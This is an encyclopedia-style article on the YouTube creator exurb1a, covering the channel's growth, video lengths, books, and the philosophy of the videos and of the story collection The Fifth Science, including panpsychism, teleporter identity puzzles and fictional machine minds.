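# exurb1a: the YouTube channel and the books

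## The channel's start and growth

exurb1a is the pseudonym of a YouTube creator and science fiction writer. The channel of that name opened in September 2013 and specialises in monologue videos, in which one voice reads a written script over pictures. The scripts are darkly comic pieces about cosmology, philosophy and mortality. Know Your Meme's *Exurb1a*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of internet culture, also counts transhumanism (the use of technology to remake human bodies and minds) and the idea that the universe is a simulation among the subjects. A large audience arrived in the spring of 2016. The first book came out the same year, and by August 2025 there were eight, five novels and three collections, according to Book Notification's *Exurb1a*, a page on a site that tracks new releases.

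exurb1a uses the handle for the videos, the social accounts and the books alike. Librarians have had to go along with this: Texas A&M University Libraries' *Geometry for ocelots*, a catalogue record for a 2021 novel, gives the author as "Exurb1a (Science fiction author)". What follows keeps to the work that exurb1a has published under the handle and to the public response to it, and leaves the person behind it alone. The fiction calls for some care too. Where a script or a story has an invented narrator, the narrator's lines are no evidence of exurb1a's own opinions. Remarks in exurb1a's own voice do exist, though they are often jokes. The author's note on Goodreads' *The Fifth Science*, a page on the book-review site, mentions "a subpar YouTube channel of the same name".

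### The first uploads

exurb1a uploaded the first video on 27 September 2013. It was "Time Travel. A How To", five minutes of illustrated explanation of how time travel might work. "Oh hello, you're alive" followed on 12 May 2014, a monologue made of the thoughts that a person has over a lifetime. Know Your Meme credits it with more than 620,000 views and 600 comments "within three years". That figure needs a little unpicking. Most of the other intervals in the entry (four months from May 2016, five from April, six from March) end in September 2016, so its writer probably read the view counter then. By that time two much bigger hits could have sent new viewers back to the older videos. Nobody should take 620,000 as the size of the audience in 2014.

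Uploads were rare in these years. In July 2025, a site that mirrors YouTube channels listed 82 videos by exurb1a, newest first. The order agrees with the five upload dates that Know Your Meme gives for videos still on the list. Only six of the 82 date from the seventeen months between the first upload and "Are We Living In A Simulation?", posted on 3 March 2015. Another eight followed by the middle of May 2016.

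### The breakthrough of 2016

On 8 February 2016 exurb1a posted "Humanity: Good Ending", a speculative timeline of the human future. The Twitter account and Facebook page date from March, as does a Reddit forum for discussing the channel. In April exurb1a opened a page on Patreon, a site where supporters pledge regular payments to creators. A website followed on 11 May.

The first of the two hits, "How Casual Sex Should Work", came on 15 May, four days after the website. It is a 76-second skit in which people flirting at a bar say bluntly what they mean, and it had over 2.04 million views within four months. On 23 May exurb1a posted "The Universe in 4 Minutes", a comic tour of physics from the smallest meaningful length to the whole cosmos, which drew more than 1.7 million views over the next several months. Know Your Meme also recorded about 1,300 comments on the skit and 3,500 on the tour,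 or roughly one comment for every 1,600 views of the skit and one for every 490 views of the tour.

The press also shared the video. Tickle (2016) posted it on the blog Laughing Squid the day it was uploaded, in *A Quick Animated Summary of Everything in the Entire Universe*. Gizmodo's *It Takes Just Four Minutes To Explain the Entire Universe* credited another blog, Twisted Sifter, for finding it, and Mental Floss' *Watch a Cheeky (and Very Brief) Explanation of the Entire Universe* credited Gizmodo. Mental Floss also repeated Gizmodo's misspelling of the handle, which left out the "r". The coverage was mostly friendly, though ScienceAlert found the video "a little bit sexist at times" as well as "hilarious and surprisingly insightful".

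exurb1a explained the video's origin in an email to HuffPost's *Cheeky Video Explains The Entire Universe In Just Over 4 Minutes*. The idea had come during a run, along with the certainty that somebody must have made such a thing already. A search turned up nothing similar, to exurb1a's amazement. The reception was "way beyond anything I expected", and exurb1a was "still fairly confused why it got so many views".

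Press coverage probably helped the channel grow, but all five articles are about the physics video, and the skit from the week before got more views. The two videos have little in common except that both are short, have rude jokes, and are easy to share with someone who has never heard of the channel. That ease of sharing may explain most of the growth, though the view counts alone can't show where the viewers came from.

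Six months after their launch, the Twitter account had more than 4,200 followers, the Facebook page more than 3,900, and the Reddit forum more than 1,700 subscribers. These numbers were small compared with the two hits' roughly 3.7 million views, but respectable for accounts that had not existed at the start of the year.

### Patreon and book sales

The Patreon page carried the line "exurb1a is creating philosophy awkwardness and dick jokes". According to Know Your Meme, it had 254 patrons after five months, or about one for every 15,000 views of the two hits. Patrons choose how much they pledge, so the monthly income can't be worked out from the number of patrons.

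exurb1a also began selling books. The first, the story collection *The Bridge to Lucy Dunne*, appeared on Product Hunt on 16 June 2016, a little over three weeks after "The Universe in 4 Minutes". According to the publisher's description on Fantastic Fiction, it collects 18 of the author's best-received stories, some already published in magazines and others first written for friends. So exurb1a was writing fiction before the channel had a large audience, though it had one by the time the book appeared.

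In 2017 exurb1a self-published a first novel, *The Prince of Milk*, as an ebook, according to an Author Wars record drawn from Amazon data. A second Author Wars record covers the 2018 paperback from Cosmia Press, which also published *Geometry for Ocelots* in 2021. The channel can publicize the books, so exurb1a doesn't need a publisher's publicity department. One upload, under two minutes long, is titled "I've written a new book and I hope you hate it".

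### How the videos grew longer

The channel's success had little effect on the pace of uploading, though the length of the videos did change. Fifteen of the listed videos came out in the 32 months up to and including "The Universe in 4 Minutes", or between five and six a year. The other 67 came out over the next nine years, or about seven a year.

The typical exurb1a video has become about four times as long. On the July 2025 list, the ten oldest videos have a median length of about 4 minutes, and the ten newest have a median of a little over 16 minutes. Each median is the midpoint between the fifth and sixth videos in order of length, which run 4:06 and 4:07 in the oldest group and 14:51 and 17:52 in the newest.

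Dividing the whole list in the same way shows when it happened.

| Videos, counted from the oldest | Median length | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 4:07 | 1:53 | 6:36 |
| 11–20 | 4:31 | 1:16 | 6:32 |
| 21–30 | 4:29 | 0:36 | 6:19 |
| 31–40 | 5:43 | 3:48 | 9:15 |
| 41–50 | 5:39 | 4:17 | 9:43 |
| 51–60 | 10:55 | 5:18 | 19:30 |
| 61–70 | 15:00 | 1:51 | 27:51 |
| 71–82 | 15:30 | 4:22 | 26:15 |

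The median video length rises by only a minute and a half over the first fifty videos, then jumps. None of the 53 oldest videos reaches ten minutes, but the next one, "and then we'll be okay", lasts nineteen and a half. Of the 29 videos from that one onward, 22 are longer than ten minutes, and the longest, "The Rememberer", is close to 28 minutes. Those 29 videos make up about 60 per cent of the full list's running time of about eleven and a half hours.

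exurb1a never gave up the short form. "The Ants", at 2:42, comes directly before "The Moon is a Door to Forever", at 13:29, and "How the Frogs Cooked Dinner", among the ten newest, runs 4:22. The shortest item of all is "An Open Letter from Exurb1a to YouTube", 36 seconds long, which exurb1a posted not many videos after the breakthrough. A median of 16 minutes therefore describes a channel that moves between sketches of a few minutes and pieces about as long as a television episode.

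The list is incomplete, which affects the early figure most. It lacks "Humanity: Good Ending", which Know Your Meme had embedded and where a removal notice now appears, and "A Shit History of Quantum Theory", which Gizmodo linked as a bonus in its article on the 2016 hit. Other videos may have been deleted, and a mirror site may also have missed some that are still on YouTube. It would take a lot of missing videos to change the result, though. With twenty videos at each end instead of ten, the medians are 4:22 and 16:20, almost the same as before.

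### The books in order

Five of the eight books are listed with a date. The date for *The Bridge to Lucy Dunne* is the day it was listed on Product Hunt, and the book may have gone on sale slightly earlier. The dates for *The Prince of Milk* and *The Fifth Science* come from Goodreads. The date for *Geometry for Ocelots* comes from its page on BookWyrm, another site for readers, and the fifth date comes from Book Notification.

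| Date | Title | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 16 June 2016 (listing) | *The Bridge to Lucy Dunne* | Stories |
| 16 February 2017 | *The Prince of Milk* | Novel |
| 24 August 2018 | *The Fifth Science* | Stories |
| 31 July 2021 | *Geometry for Ocelots* | Novel |
| 29 August 2025 | *Sublimia Syndrome* | Novel |

*Logic Beach: Part I*, another novel, belongs on the same shelf.

The books have far fewer readers than the channel has viewers, but the number is considerable for books with so little publishing support. Goodreads showed 6,114 ratings for *The Fifth Science*, 87 per cent of them four or five stars, on a page whose latest review was from the end of January 2026. Readers choose whether to rate a book, and many of these must have already liked the videos, so the ratings are a poor guide to what someone new to exurb1a would think of it. Another 9,381 people had marked the book as one they wanted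 to read, and 5,545 had done the same for *The Prince of Milk*.

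## How the videos combine jokes, science and dread

The Patreon page describes exurb1a's work in terms of philosophy and dick jokes. Another short description circulating in 2016, quoted by Gizmodo, was "spacey stuff and existential angst". Together they cover most of what goes into a monologue video: some physics or philosophy, some dread about death or meaning, and many jokes, often rude. It is less clear whether the jokes help explain anything or only make the explanation easier to sit through.

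### "The Universe in 4 Minutes", from start to finish

exurb1a's 2016 physics hit tries to cover the whole of nature. Gizmodo likens it to *Powers of Ten*, the 1977 film by Charles and Ray Eames in which a camera pulls back from a picnic until the galaxies are specks. exurb1a starts at a much smaller scale, the Planck length, and moves up through neutrinos, quarks and atoms to the periodic table, the four forces and the Standard Model (physicists' account of the known particles and how they interact). The video then covers DNA, cells, everyday objects, the solar system and the most distant galaxies, with brief detours into parallel universes and hidden dimensions of space.

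About 62 factors of ten separate the Planck length from the width of the observable universe. The video would cover one factor every four seconds at an even pace. The Eameses' camera takes ten seconds to cover each one as it pulls back.

The opening joke calls the Planck length "the Tyrion Lannister of physics", after the sharp-witted dwarf in *Game of Thrones*. The joke doesn't convey how small the length is, but it replaces a number nobody can picture, a decimal point followed by 34 zeros, with a character much of the audience in 2016 would have recognised. The comparison also fits because Tyrion is small but very important to the plot, as the Planck length is to theoretical physics.

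A definition comes with it: "the smallest thing you can sensibly talk about". For eight words this is pretty good. The Perimeter Institute, a Canadian centre for theoretical physics, explains that current theories break down at the Planck length and that going smaller would take entirely different ones, which is roughly what "sensibly" conveys. The weak word is "thing". The Planck length is a distance, and no known object has that size. It belongs to a set of units that Max Planck defined in 1899, using constants of nature so that the units would not depend on human choices such as the metre. In modern notation it is

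ℓ = √(ħG/c³) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres,

where G measures the strength of gravity, c is the speed of light and ħ sets the scale of quantum effects. The number comes out of arithmetic. No instrument has got anywhere near it.

Theories are thought to fail near the Planck length because seeing finer detail takes shorter wavelengths, which means packing more energy into less space. By the usual estimate, the energy needed at that scale would make a black hole, which would hide whatever the experimenter was trying to see. IAI's *The Planck Scale isn't the limit physicists think it is* calls this sort of limit a "mere heuristic", since any prediction of where a theory fails depends on assumptions about the unseen reality beyond it. So exurb1a's definition, like most popular accounts, is a little too confident.

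The theoretical physicist Ethan Neil explains in CU Boulder's *What is the smallest thing in the universe?* (2025) that the smallest object, as opposed to the smallest length, depends on what "small" means. Quarks may have no size at all. The Perimeter Institute puts them at least 10¹⁸ times smaller than a person, and the Planck length 10³⁴ times smaller than a person. So exurb1a may skip as many as sixteen factors of ten in moving from the Planck length to quarks, nearly as many as lie between a quark and the viewer. Gizmodo's account of the video lists neutrinos before quarks, which is the right order by mass, though the two can't be ordered by size.

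In Gizmodo's account, atoms appear with "their kinky threesomes" of protons, neutrons and electrons. The phrase is a decent memory aid, but it is wrong about ordinary hydrogen, the most common atom in the universe, which has one proton, one electron and no neutron. It also leaves out that the protons and neutrons are packed into a tiny nucleus, with the electrons far outside.

The later stops have a different problem. The Standard Model covers three of the four forces and omits gravity, so it doesn't fit with the item next to it on the tour. Parallel universes and hidden dimensions are conjectures without experimental support, whereas anyone with a school laboratory can extract DNA from a strawberry. In a list this fast, they all sound equally settled unless the narrator separates them. Gizmodo nevertheless offered the video as a "quick refresher course" and recommended another exurb1a video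 to anyone wanting more "irreverent but pretty darned accurate physics". "Refresher" seems right, because the jokes work best as reminders for people who have met the ideas before. A newcomer would learn the names in order but not much about why anyone believes the ideas.

The last line is "Nothing means anything and we are all going to die." After a tour of everything, it begins with "nothing" and turns abruptly from the furthest galaxies to the viewer's own death. This works as comedy but would be a poor argument. The tour can make viewers feel insignificant without giving them any reason to believe they are, because size has little to do with meaning. A person as wide as a galaxy could still wonder what life was for, and living for ever would not make a pointless life meaningful.

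### Which habits recur

exurb1a opens that video with a unit of length. A much later one, "Absurdism | How to Party at the End of Meaning", opens with a contrast between two schools of philosophy, according to BriefRead's *Absurdism*, a summary with timings. A question at the start is therefore no fixed part of the form, natural as it would be for a channel about big questions. Questions aren't especially common in the titles either. Of the 82 titles on the mirror site's list of exurb1a videos, eight have a question mark, while eleven offer a how-to, a guide, advice or instructions. In several of those the joke is that nobody could follow the instructions, as with "How to Colonise the Galaxy" and "How to Be Correct About Everything All the Time".

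Bathos, the sudden fall from the grand to the trivial, appears much more consistently. Examples include the comparison of a fundamental length to a television character and titles such as "Reality is an Episode of Good TV and We're All Silly Fucking Cats". Another title, "Ether/Or", puns on Kierkegaard's *Either/Or*, and its subtitle moves from black holes to an Amazon review in one sentence. The order can also be reversed. A piece of advice on Goodreads' *Geometry for Ocelots Quotes*, a page of lines from the novel, starts with cheap socks and ends with how to tell that you are in love.

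Bathos can also help with the teaching. *The Intricacies of Quantum Mechanics Explained in Five Minutes Using Ducks* (Page, 2017), a Laughing Squid post of exurb1a's quantum video, includes a joke that begins "What a silly way to build a universe" and continues "My brother could do better and I don't even have one." Quantum mechanics makes most people feel stupid, but the joke treats the universe as badly built, so confused viewers can blame whoever built it instead of themselves.

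Three of the 82 video titles contain a swear word, and all three are among the 35 oldest. The newer scripts may still contain as much swearing as the older ones.

Not all the videos end with consolation. "The Universe in 4 Minutes" has none, except perhaps the laugh, while roughly the last quarter of the absurdism video is consolation, not counting a closing advertisement.

### Explainers, addresses and stories

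The physics tour, the duck video and the first upload, on time travel, are explainers, so anybody can check their scripts against a textbook. Ducks are an odd choice for explaining quantum mechanics, and perhaps that is the joke. On the usual account, a quantum particle, unlike a duck, has no definite position until someone measures it.

The videos that address the viewer are about the person watching. Twelve of the titles contain "you" or a form of it, and several sound like bad news: "You Will Never Do Anything Remarkable", "You (Probably) Don't Exist", "How You're Probably Going to Die". "Oh hello, you're alive" is gentler. The lifetime of musings that Know Your Meme describes, like the physics tour, covers an enormous range in about four minutes. Compression is less likely to cause errors here than in the physics tour, because there is no textbook to contradict. But thoughts that have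 to suit every viewer may be too vague to describe any of them well.

In the stories, exurb1a is free from both obligations. The title of "Humanity: Good Ending", the 2016 timeline, borrows a term from video games in which the player's choices decide how things turn out, and it implies that bad endings are also possible. The "we" in "We're the Last Humans Left" must be invented characters, since no viewer could truthfully say the same. Viewers can't fact-check a story like that, but it needs to be coherent and make them care, and exurb1a has given some of the stories far more time than the early explainers got.

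The kinds mix freely. In the absurdism video exurb1a explains a philosopher, tells a true story and then turns to the audience.

### Absurdism and self-made meaning

The video follows Albert Camus, the French writer who set out absurdism in *The Myth of Sisyphus* (1942). BriefRead divides it as follows.

| Part | Starts at | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Nihilism and existentialism | 0:00 | 0:58 |
| Camus and the absurd | 0:58 | 1:37 |
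| Paradoxes of nature and of human life | 2:35 | 3:28 |
| Shackleton's Antarctic expedition | 6:03 | 1:31 |
| Living with absurdity | 7:34 | 1:47 |
| Absurdism as a response, not an answer | 9:21 | 0:56 |
| Advertisement for exurb1a's book *Poems for the Lost* | 10:17 | 1:04 |

The speaker advertises exurb1a's own poems, and so is presumably exurb1a rather than an invented narrator. But BriefRead paraphrases, so its wording may not be exurb1a's.

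The starting point is nihilism, the view that life has no meaning. Existentialists agree that life has no ready-made meaning, but hold that people are free to make their own and are responsible for what they make. *Sean Kelly*, a Lex Fridman Podcast interview with the Harvard philosopher, describes the common thread as the idea that people become who they are by living their lives. exurb1a expresses sympathy with this, partly because competent authorities seem so scarce.

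Camus accepted the freedom but disagreed about what to do with it. He used "the absurd" to mean the mismatch between people, who crave meaning, and a universe that supplies none. The mismatch requires both sides, since a stone has no cravings and a universe with a built-in purpose would satisfy ours. exurb1a goes through the three responses that Camus considered: suicide, a leap of faith, and living in full awareness of the mismatch. Camus rejected suicide because it removes the person who craves meaning, and faith because it denies that the universe lacks it. Absurdists and nihilists can therefore agree completely about the universe while disagreeing about how to respond to it. In an interview quoted by The Marginalian (2026), a site of essays on books and ideas, Camus called accepting absurdity a necessary step and added that "it should not become a dead end".

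Before offering a cure, exurb1a makes the problem worse. A third of the video, excluding the advertisement, covers things that don't make sense: why there is something rather than nothing (the title of one of the oldest uploads), why terrible things happen to good people, and whether matter can be divided forever. "The Universe in 4 Minutes" settles the last question in its opening seconds with a joke and the claim that there is a smallest thing, but this video treats it as a question nobody can answer.

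exurb1a finds a way out in the story of Ernest Shackleton, whose ship, the *Endurance*, sailed for Antarctica in 1914 and was crushed by ice. The stranded crew put on plays, took moonlit walks and laughed a lot. exurb1a says everyone is marooned in the same way, in a body and a period of history that nobody chose. The speaker then recommends passion, freedom and revolt, which matches Camus's own list, quoted in The Marginalian as "my revolt, my freedom, and my passion". BriefRead's version of the advice includes "living inside a paradox and still doing the dishes". The bathos remains, but this time it consoles, because doing the dishes is something a person can manage.

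It also includes being kinder, which is harder to find in *The Myth of Sisyphus*. Camus argues there for having as much experience as possible, and his models include Don Juan and a conqueror, neither of whom is known for kindness. He didn't discuss the ethics of revolt at length until *The Rebel* (1951). exurb1a encourages viewers to be kind but gives no argument for why a rebel should be, when cruelty would defy the universe just as well.

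An earlier title, "Meaning is a Jumper That You Have to Knit Yourself", sounds more existentialist. It describes meaning as something useful that people make themselves, not something that comes from the cosmos. The absurdism video presents making one's own meaning as part of the view that Camus departs from, so the two titles suggest slightly different philosophies. They are still close, because Camus hoped that revolt might help in "restoring a relative meaning to existence", and a jumper is a fair image of relative meaning, since it warms only the person wearing it.

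Self-made meaning is fragile because it depends on the person who makes it. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *John Vervaeke*, the cognitive scientist sets aside the meaning *of* life and asks what makes people rate their lives as worth the suffering. His answer is a sense of connection to themselves, to other people and to the world, especially to things whose value does not depend on them. If he is right, self-made meaning does not meet this need. A person who decides that stamp collecting gives life its meaning can later decide otherwise, and knowing this makes it hard to take stamp collecting seriously. A moral version of the worry comes up in the interview with Kelly, which discusses whether an existentialist can criticise how anyone lives. Kelly answers that Sartre allowed one criticism, bad faith, which is roughly the pretence of having had no choice. That criticism would not apply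 to someone who knowingly chose to be cruel.

exurb1a has a partial reply. Absurdism, in the last part of the video, is a way of engaging with the mystery and makes no claim to solve it, so it never promised the independent value that Vervaeke thinks people want. But the video's best material leans towards Vervaeke. Shackleton's men did not each invent a private meaning on the ice. They had one another, and they wanted to get home, which all 28 of them eventually did. The closing thought, that being alive is weird and wonderful whether or not anyone ever explains it, concerns something that no viewer made. exurb1a seems to be recommending that people notice what is already worth having, which is better advice than knitting and rather different from it.

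### Feelings, pictures and ideas

exurb1a has made two videos about writing: "Feelings, Pictures, and Ideas: A very simple theory of why good stories are good" and, a dozen uploads later, "thoughts about writing", which is about twice as long. The first title is a handy checklist for the monologues themselves. "The Universe in 4 Minutes" is nearly all ideas, with quick pictures attached as jokes, and it saves the feeling for its last line. In the absurdism video the idea comes first, the hopelessness builds through three and a half minutes of paradoxes, and only then does exurb1a bring in the picture, a crew putting on plays beside a wrecked ship. It is the part of the video that a viewer could most easily retell to a friend.

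## Consciousness and machine minds in The Fifth Science and the videos

The absurdism video ends on how odd it is to be alive at all. *The Fifth Science*, exurb1a's 2018 story collection, is about the narrower puzzle of why some matter has experiences and whether people could one day give experiences to matter that has none.

The stories share a Galactic Human Empire. According to the blurb on Goodreads, it is based on four sciences (logic, physics, psychology and sociology) and lasts for 100,000 years, until a fifth science "killed the empire stone dead". The fifth is the science of consciousness, and by the later stories it lets people wake up ordinary matter, including stars, with bad results. According to a review on the blog Lunar Flaneur (2022), the stars in "Be Awake, Be Good" have tied in a vote on whether to re-engineer the universe, which might suit them better but would make biological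 life impossible. Emissaries from two of the last human planets race to wake one more star and shape its personality before it votes.

A fan wiki's page on the title gives a second explanation. It says that in the afterword exurb1a counts four fundamental forces in physics and wonders whether consciousness might be a fifth. The two explanations aren't quite consistent, since a new science doesn't need a new force, and biology never had one.

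The wiki is useful, but it covers only the first five stories. The other seven are labelled "pending ingest", which suggests that software wrote at least some of the wiki. Its front page, *Overview*, gives the number of stories as 13, but the chapter list on the same page has 12, plus an introduction, a timeline and an afterword. The blurb also gives 12, which is correct. The thirteenth may be the timeline, which the Lunar Flaneur reviewer also treats as a story.

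### The theory behind the title

Panpsychism is the view that consciousness is a basic feature of matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism* explains that a panpsychist needn't think that rocks have minds or that electrons have thoughts. On this view, an electron might have some experience too simple for anyone to picture, while a rock is just a collection of such particles with no experience of its own.

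Thomas Nagel's 1979 version of the main argument has four premises: living things consist of ordinary matter with nothing added, their mental states are real, the properties of a complex thing must follow intelligibly from the properties of its parts, and experience doesn't follow from physical properties alone. If all four are true, the parts must have some further property that physics leaves out and from which experience does follow. Galen Strawson illustrates the third premise with liquids. No single molecule is liquid, but anyone who knows how the molecules slide past one another can see why many of them together are. Nobody can explain in the same way how neurons give rise to pain. Strawson concludes that the parts must already be conscious.

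The fourth premise is the easiest to doubt. Nobody has yet derived experience from physics, but nobody could derive life from chemistry in 1800 either. Panpsychists reply that explaining life only required explaining what organisms do, whereas explaining pain also requires explaining how it feels, which a better account of what neurons do may never achieve.

The main objection to panpsychism is the combination problem, which goes back to William James. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), James imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a sentence. However closely the men stand together, none of them thinks the whole sentence, and no thirteenth mind appears that does. A brain full of faintly conscious particles seems to pose the same problem. Philip Goff has argued against Strawson that if panpsychists can't explain how small minds make a large one, their theory has a gap just as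 other theories do, only in a different place. Some philosophers therefore start with a conscious universe of which people are parts, but they then have to explain how one mind divides into many.

exurb1a takes a side. The afterword includes a declaration of being "a fairly strong devotee" of panpsychism, according to the wiki's *Notes on Why Stuff Got Written*. The devotion has limits, though. In a passage quoted on the wiki's own *Panpsychism* page, exurb1a would be "very surprised if there really is a 'consciousness' particle out there". That is less of a retreat than it sounds. A panpsychist thinks that the familiar particles have experience already, so there is no need for an extra one.

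exurb1a also concedes, according to *Consciousness*, another wiki page, that there is no evidence yet that anyone can reproduce consciousness outside a brain, and that it may turn out to be native to neurons. This is consistent with panpsychism too. Even if every particle has some experience, it doesn't follow that a computer has any, because nobody knows which arrangements of particles add up to a single mind. The combination problem comes back here as a practical question about machines.

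The dedication is bolder. It is addressed to the engineers and scientists "who will one day build minds" and adds, "Hello from a time when we thought it was all magic." The wiki's *Introduction* similarly describes the opening chapter as exploring how people might learn to make non-conscious matter conscious. So outside the fiction, exurb1a seems to think, roughly, that consciousness is probably present at every level of matter, that machines might have it one day, and that nobody can yet show they will.

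### A mind that changes bodies

The narrator of the first story has no body of its own. According to the wiki's page on *For Every Dove a Bullet*, it begins in the early twentieth century as a second mind inside a murderous law clerk, learns to control his body and forces him into a sanatorium. After the clerk kills himself, it enters a philosophy professor in the 1920s and nudges him into falling in love and developing a theory called Mentalic Ontology. Thousands of years later, it settles in an ambitious scientist named Pasternak and offers him political power in exchange for research into consciousness. Pasternak comes to rule 319 worlds and builds a particle collider on the scale of the Earth–Moon system to look for the particle that carries the fifth force. Before the experiment can run, Pasternak and the narrator are trapped in the beam chamber and killed by Evie, a second bodiless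 mind that split off from the narrator in the professor's day. Evie kills them in the name of Pasternak's millions of victims.

Philosophers have told stories like this since John Locke imagined a prince's memories moving into a cobbler's body. Locke thought that the person goes wherever the memories go, and the story makes this easy to accept, because the same "I" narrates it through one body after another. But Evie split off from the narrator, and if she remembers its earlier life, Locke's test gives her as good a claim to that life as the narrator has. She still judges the narrator as somebody else, and as worse than the clerk, so two minds can share a past and be different people.

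It is less clear that the story illustrates panpsychism. The wiki treats Mentalic Ontology as the book's name for panpsychism, but in the passage that defines the term, which a Goodreads reader has copied out, mind is "the product of a very particular complexity". This implies that a lone electron has no mind, which is close to the opposite of panpsychism, where experience is there from the start and complexity only organises it.

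The narrator doesn't fit either theory well. A pattern has to exist in something, as a tune exists in the air or in the groove of a record, but the narrator leaves a dead brain and drifts until it finds another. People used to call such a mind a soul, and part of panpsychism's appeal is that it does without souls. The afterword may explain the mixture, since exurb1a traces the story to both panpsychism and David Mitchell's novel *The Bone Clocks*, which has wandering spirits in it. The spirits seem to have influenced the story more than panpsychism did.

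### Who steps out of the teleporter

"The Menagerie" is a better thought experiment because it doesn't depend on the existence of a soul. Isaac Bernhardt, a doctor who assesses machine minds for the empire, wakes up in an underwater research station. His host explains that a teleporter sent him there to examine some ailing machines. His first patient, a three-eyed sphere called Oscar, somehow knows his wife's name and his house number. Bernhardt eventually learns that Oscar runs the station, that the empire handed him over as part of a peace deal, and that the cells are full of other Bernhardts, dead, screaming or mute. The machines have rebuilt him thousands of times, according to the wiki's page on *The Menagerie*.

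According to the wiki's *Topology Casting*, the machine records the position and velocity of every particle in the traveller's body, as far as quantum uncertainty allows. It then destroys the body with a grid of lasers and transmits the record across the galaxy, where other equipment builds a new body to match.

Suppose that all this works perfectly, and one man steps in on Earth and one man steps out at the station. If a person is a pattern of memories and character, the man has travelled, but if a person is a particular living body, he is dead and a new man has begun life with his memories. Asking the man at the station won't settle it, because on either theory he would remember stepping in and feel fine.

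If the lasers are switched off, the man on Earth walks out of the booth and goes home, while another man steps out at the station. They can't both be the original traveller, because then they would be the same person, and one can have toothache while the other doesn't. The man on Earth has the better claim, since he has the same body and nothing has interrupted his life. So the man at the station is a copy. But he is exactly like the man who stepped out in the first case, built from the same record in the same way. If he is only a copy, it is hard to see how the man in the first case could have been the traveller, when the only difference was a laser firing on another planet.

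There are three possible responses, and each has a drawback. One is to accept that the machine kills the traveller every time. Another is to hold that the copy counts as the traveller as long as nobody else has a better claim. This is consistent, but it means that the traveller survives as the copy only because the lasers burn his original body. The third is Derek Parfit's. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that people care too much about which future person is *them*, and that what matters is that somebody carries on their memories, character and plans, which happens in both cases. On this view, being destroyed and copied is about as good as ordinary survival.

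Parfit's answer is harder to accept if the lasers fire ten minutes late, giving the man on Earth time to hear that his copy has arrived safely. Few people in his position would find much comfort in the news. Yet a ten-minute delay seems too short to make the difference between travelling and being killed.

exurb1a's own opinion is on record here. The afterword has a complaint that science fiction never admits how awful teleporters would be. They are "basically just cloning people", and exurb1a goes on to ask "what would stop you doing it thousands and thousands of times?" The second complaint holds even for readers who side with Parfit. Whether or not a copy is the traveller, it can suffer, and anyone who keeps the record can make as many as they like. In the story the empire's officials worry about duplicates for a different reason. They insist on the lasers because the empire "couldn't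 tolerate" two of the same person, which is a rule about paperwork more than about survival.

The copies in the story are also defective. Each breaks down within 48 hours and hears the second movement of Beethoven's Seventh Symphony in his head, for reasons that nobody at the station understands. The wiki suggests that the music may hint at something like a soul, which the scan fails to capture. That reads a lot into the music, which could be a copying fault, like the streak a faulty photocopier leaves on every page. Such a fault is no evidence that the original had some quality that can't be copied.

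If anything, the breakdowns make the puzzle too easy, because any reader can see that something has gone wrong. The next story, "A Dictionary", presents a harder version, in which senior officials routinely use teleporters and the narrator, a surgeon, takes several trips with no reported harm. If exurb1a is right about cloning, each trip kills the passenger, who then can't report it.

### Uploading and the second gamble

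exurb1a has also made videos called "How Do Teleporters Work?" and "Problems With Mind Uploading", and the two subjects share most of their philosophy. Mind uploading, the hypothetical copying of a person's mind into a computer, is a teleporter with a computer at the far end. The scan may destroy the brain or leave it alone. If it leaves it alone, the person gets up from the table, still mortal, and goes home while a program somewhere else enjoys the benefits.

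Unlike teleportation, uploading also raises the question of whether the copy is conscious. Nobody doubts that a teleporter's copy is, because it has a living brain, but an upload might not be. People who think the right pattern is enough for a mind will expect the upload to have one. A panpsychist can't be so sure. Panpsychists think the computer's chips consist of conscious particles, but they think the same of rocks, so this doesn't show that the upload has a mind.

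A person who is uploaded therefore survives only if the program is conscious and is the same person. Someone who gives the program an even chance of being conscious, and an even chance of being the same person if it is conscious, should put the chance of survival at one in four.

### From tools to heirs

The machine minds of *The Fifth Science* start as tools and gain legal rights fairly early, but those rights help them little. The book counts years from the publication of a new method for doing physics. In year 201, the United Nations grants machine minds civil rights "with many caveats", according to the wiki's *Mechanical Intelligence* page. An artificial crew reaches a distant destination in 292 and declares an independent republic three years later.

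The caveats must have left humans a lot of power over machine minds, because Bernhardt's work is still allowed centuries later. He wipes machine minds, by then called "arties", alters their personalities or takes them apart. He has carried out about 5,000 evaluations, ordered 2,806 "deconstructions" and released one patient. The arties eventually rebel and capture several worlds. Oscar then treats Bernhardt as Bernhardt treated them, and taunts him that arties are artificial, so "Why not treat them such?"

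Oscar's experiments count as revenge only if arties can suffer. If they feel nothing, Bernhardt did them no harm by dismantling 2,806 of them, and the experiments are unprovoked torture. Oscar behaves like someone with a grudge, which is either evidence of feeling or a very good imitation of it. Bernhardt's job was to tell the difference, and in more than half of his cases he made a decision that couldn't be undone. Even if he was usually right, he acted with a lot of confidence for someone in a field with no agreed test.

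In "And the Leaves All Sing of God", the machines, now called "mInds", peacefully inherit an unnamed "mother planet" that may be Earth. According to the wiki's page on the story, an empire ends quietly, and the mInds then turn the empty world into a garden where nothing dies.

Knowledge threatens them. Early in their history, one mInd kills itself after studying a cluster of galaxies, and centuries later another does the same after working on a problem in subatomic physics. The others build an investigator, the Submariner, that is unable to kill itself. It looks at both problems and never communicates again. Long afterwards, in the garden, a third mInd kills itself after centuries of watching forests move in storms. Several mInds each study part of the storm data and find nothing. Young mInds start looking at all the data together, out of bravado or rebellion, and over the next century millions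 die, according to *The Quandary Crisis*.

A philosopher called Aleph ends the dying with a speech. Aleph argues that the three problems lie at the largest scale, the smallest and the one in between because anyone leaving a message for a finder of unknown size would put it in those places. Aleph concedes that there may be no sender and that the "message" may simply be a truth about nature. Either way, Aleph says, the minds should develop their sciences until they can bear to read it. They do, and eventually they understand enough to leave for a state that the narrator can't name.

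The lines of the decoded message quoted in *The Message* support something vaguer than panpsychism, though the wiki treats the message as the book's clearest endorsement of that view. In these lines, all phenomena are "expressions of a single phenomenon", and droplets that think themselves separate are still ocean. A strict materialist could agree with the first claim, since materialists also think that everything is one kind of stuff. The droplet image is closer to the theory that begins with a conscious universe, but only if the ocean has a mind, which the quoted lines don't quite establish. The speaker is also an unnamed "we" in the far future, so the message adds nothing to what exurb1a admits to believing in the afterword.

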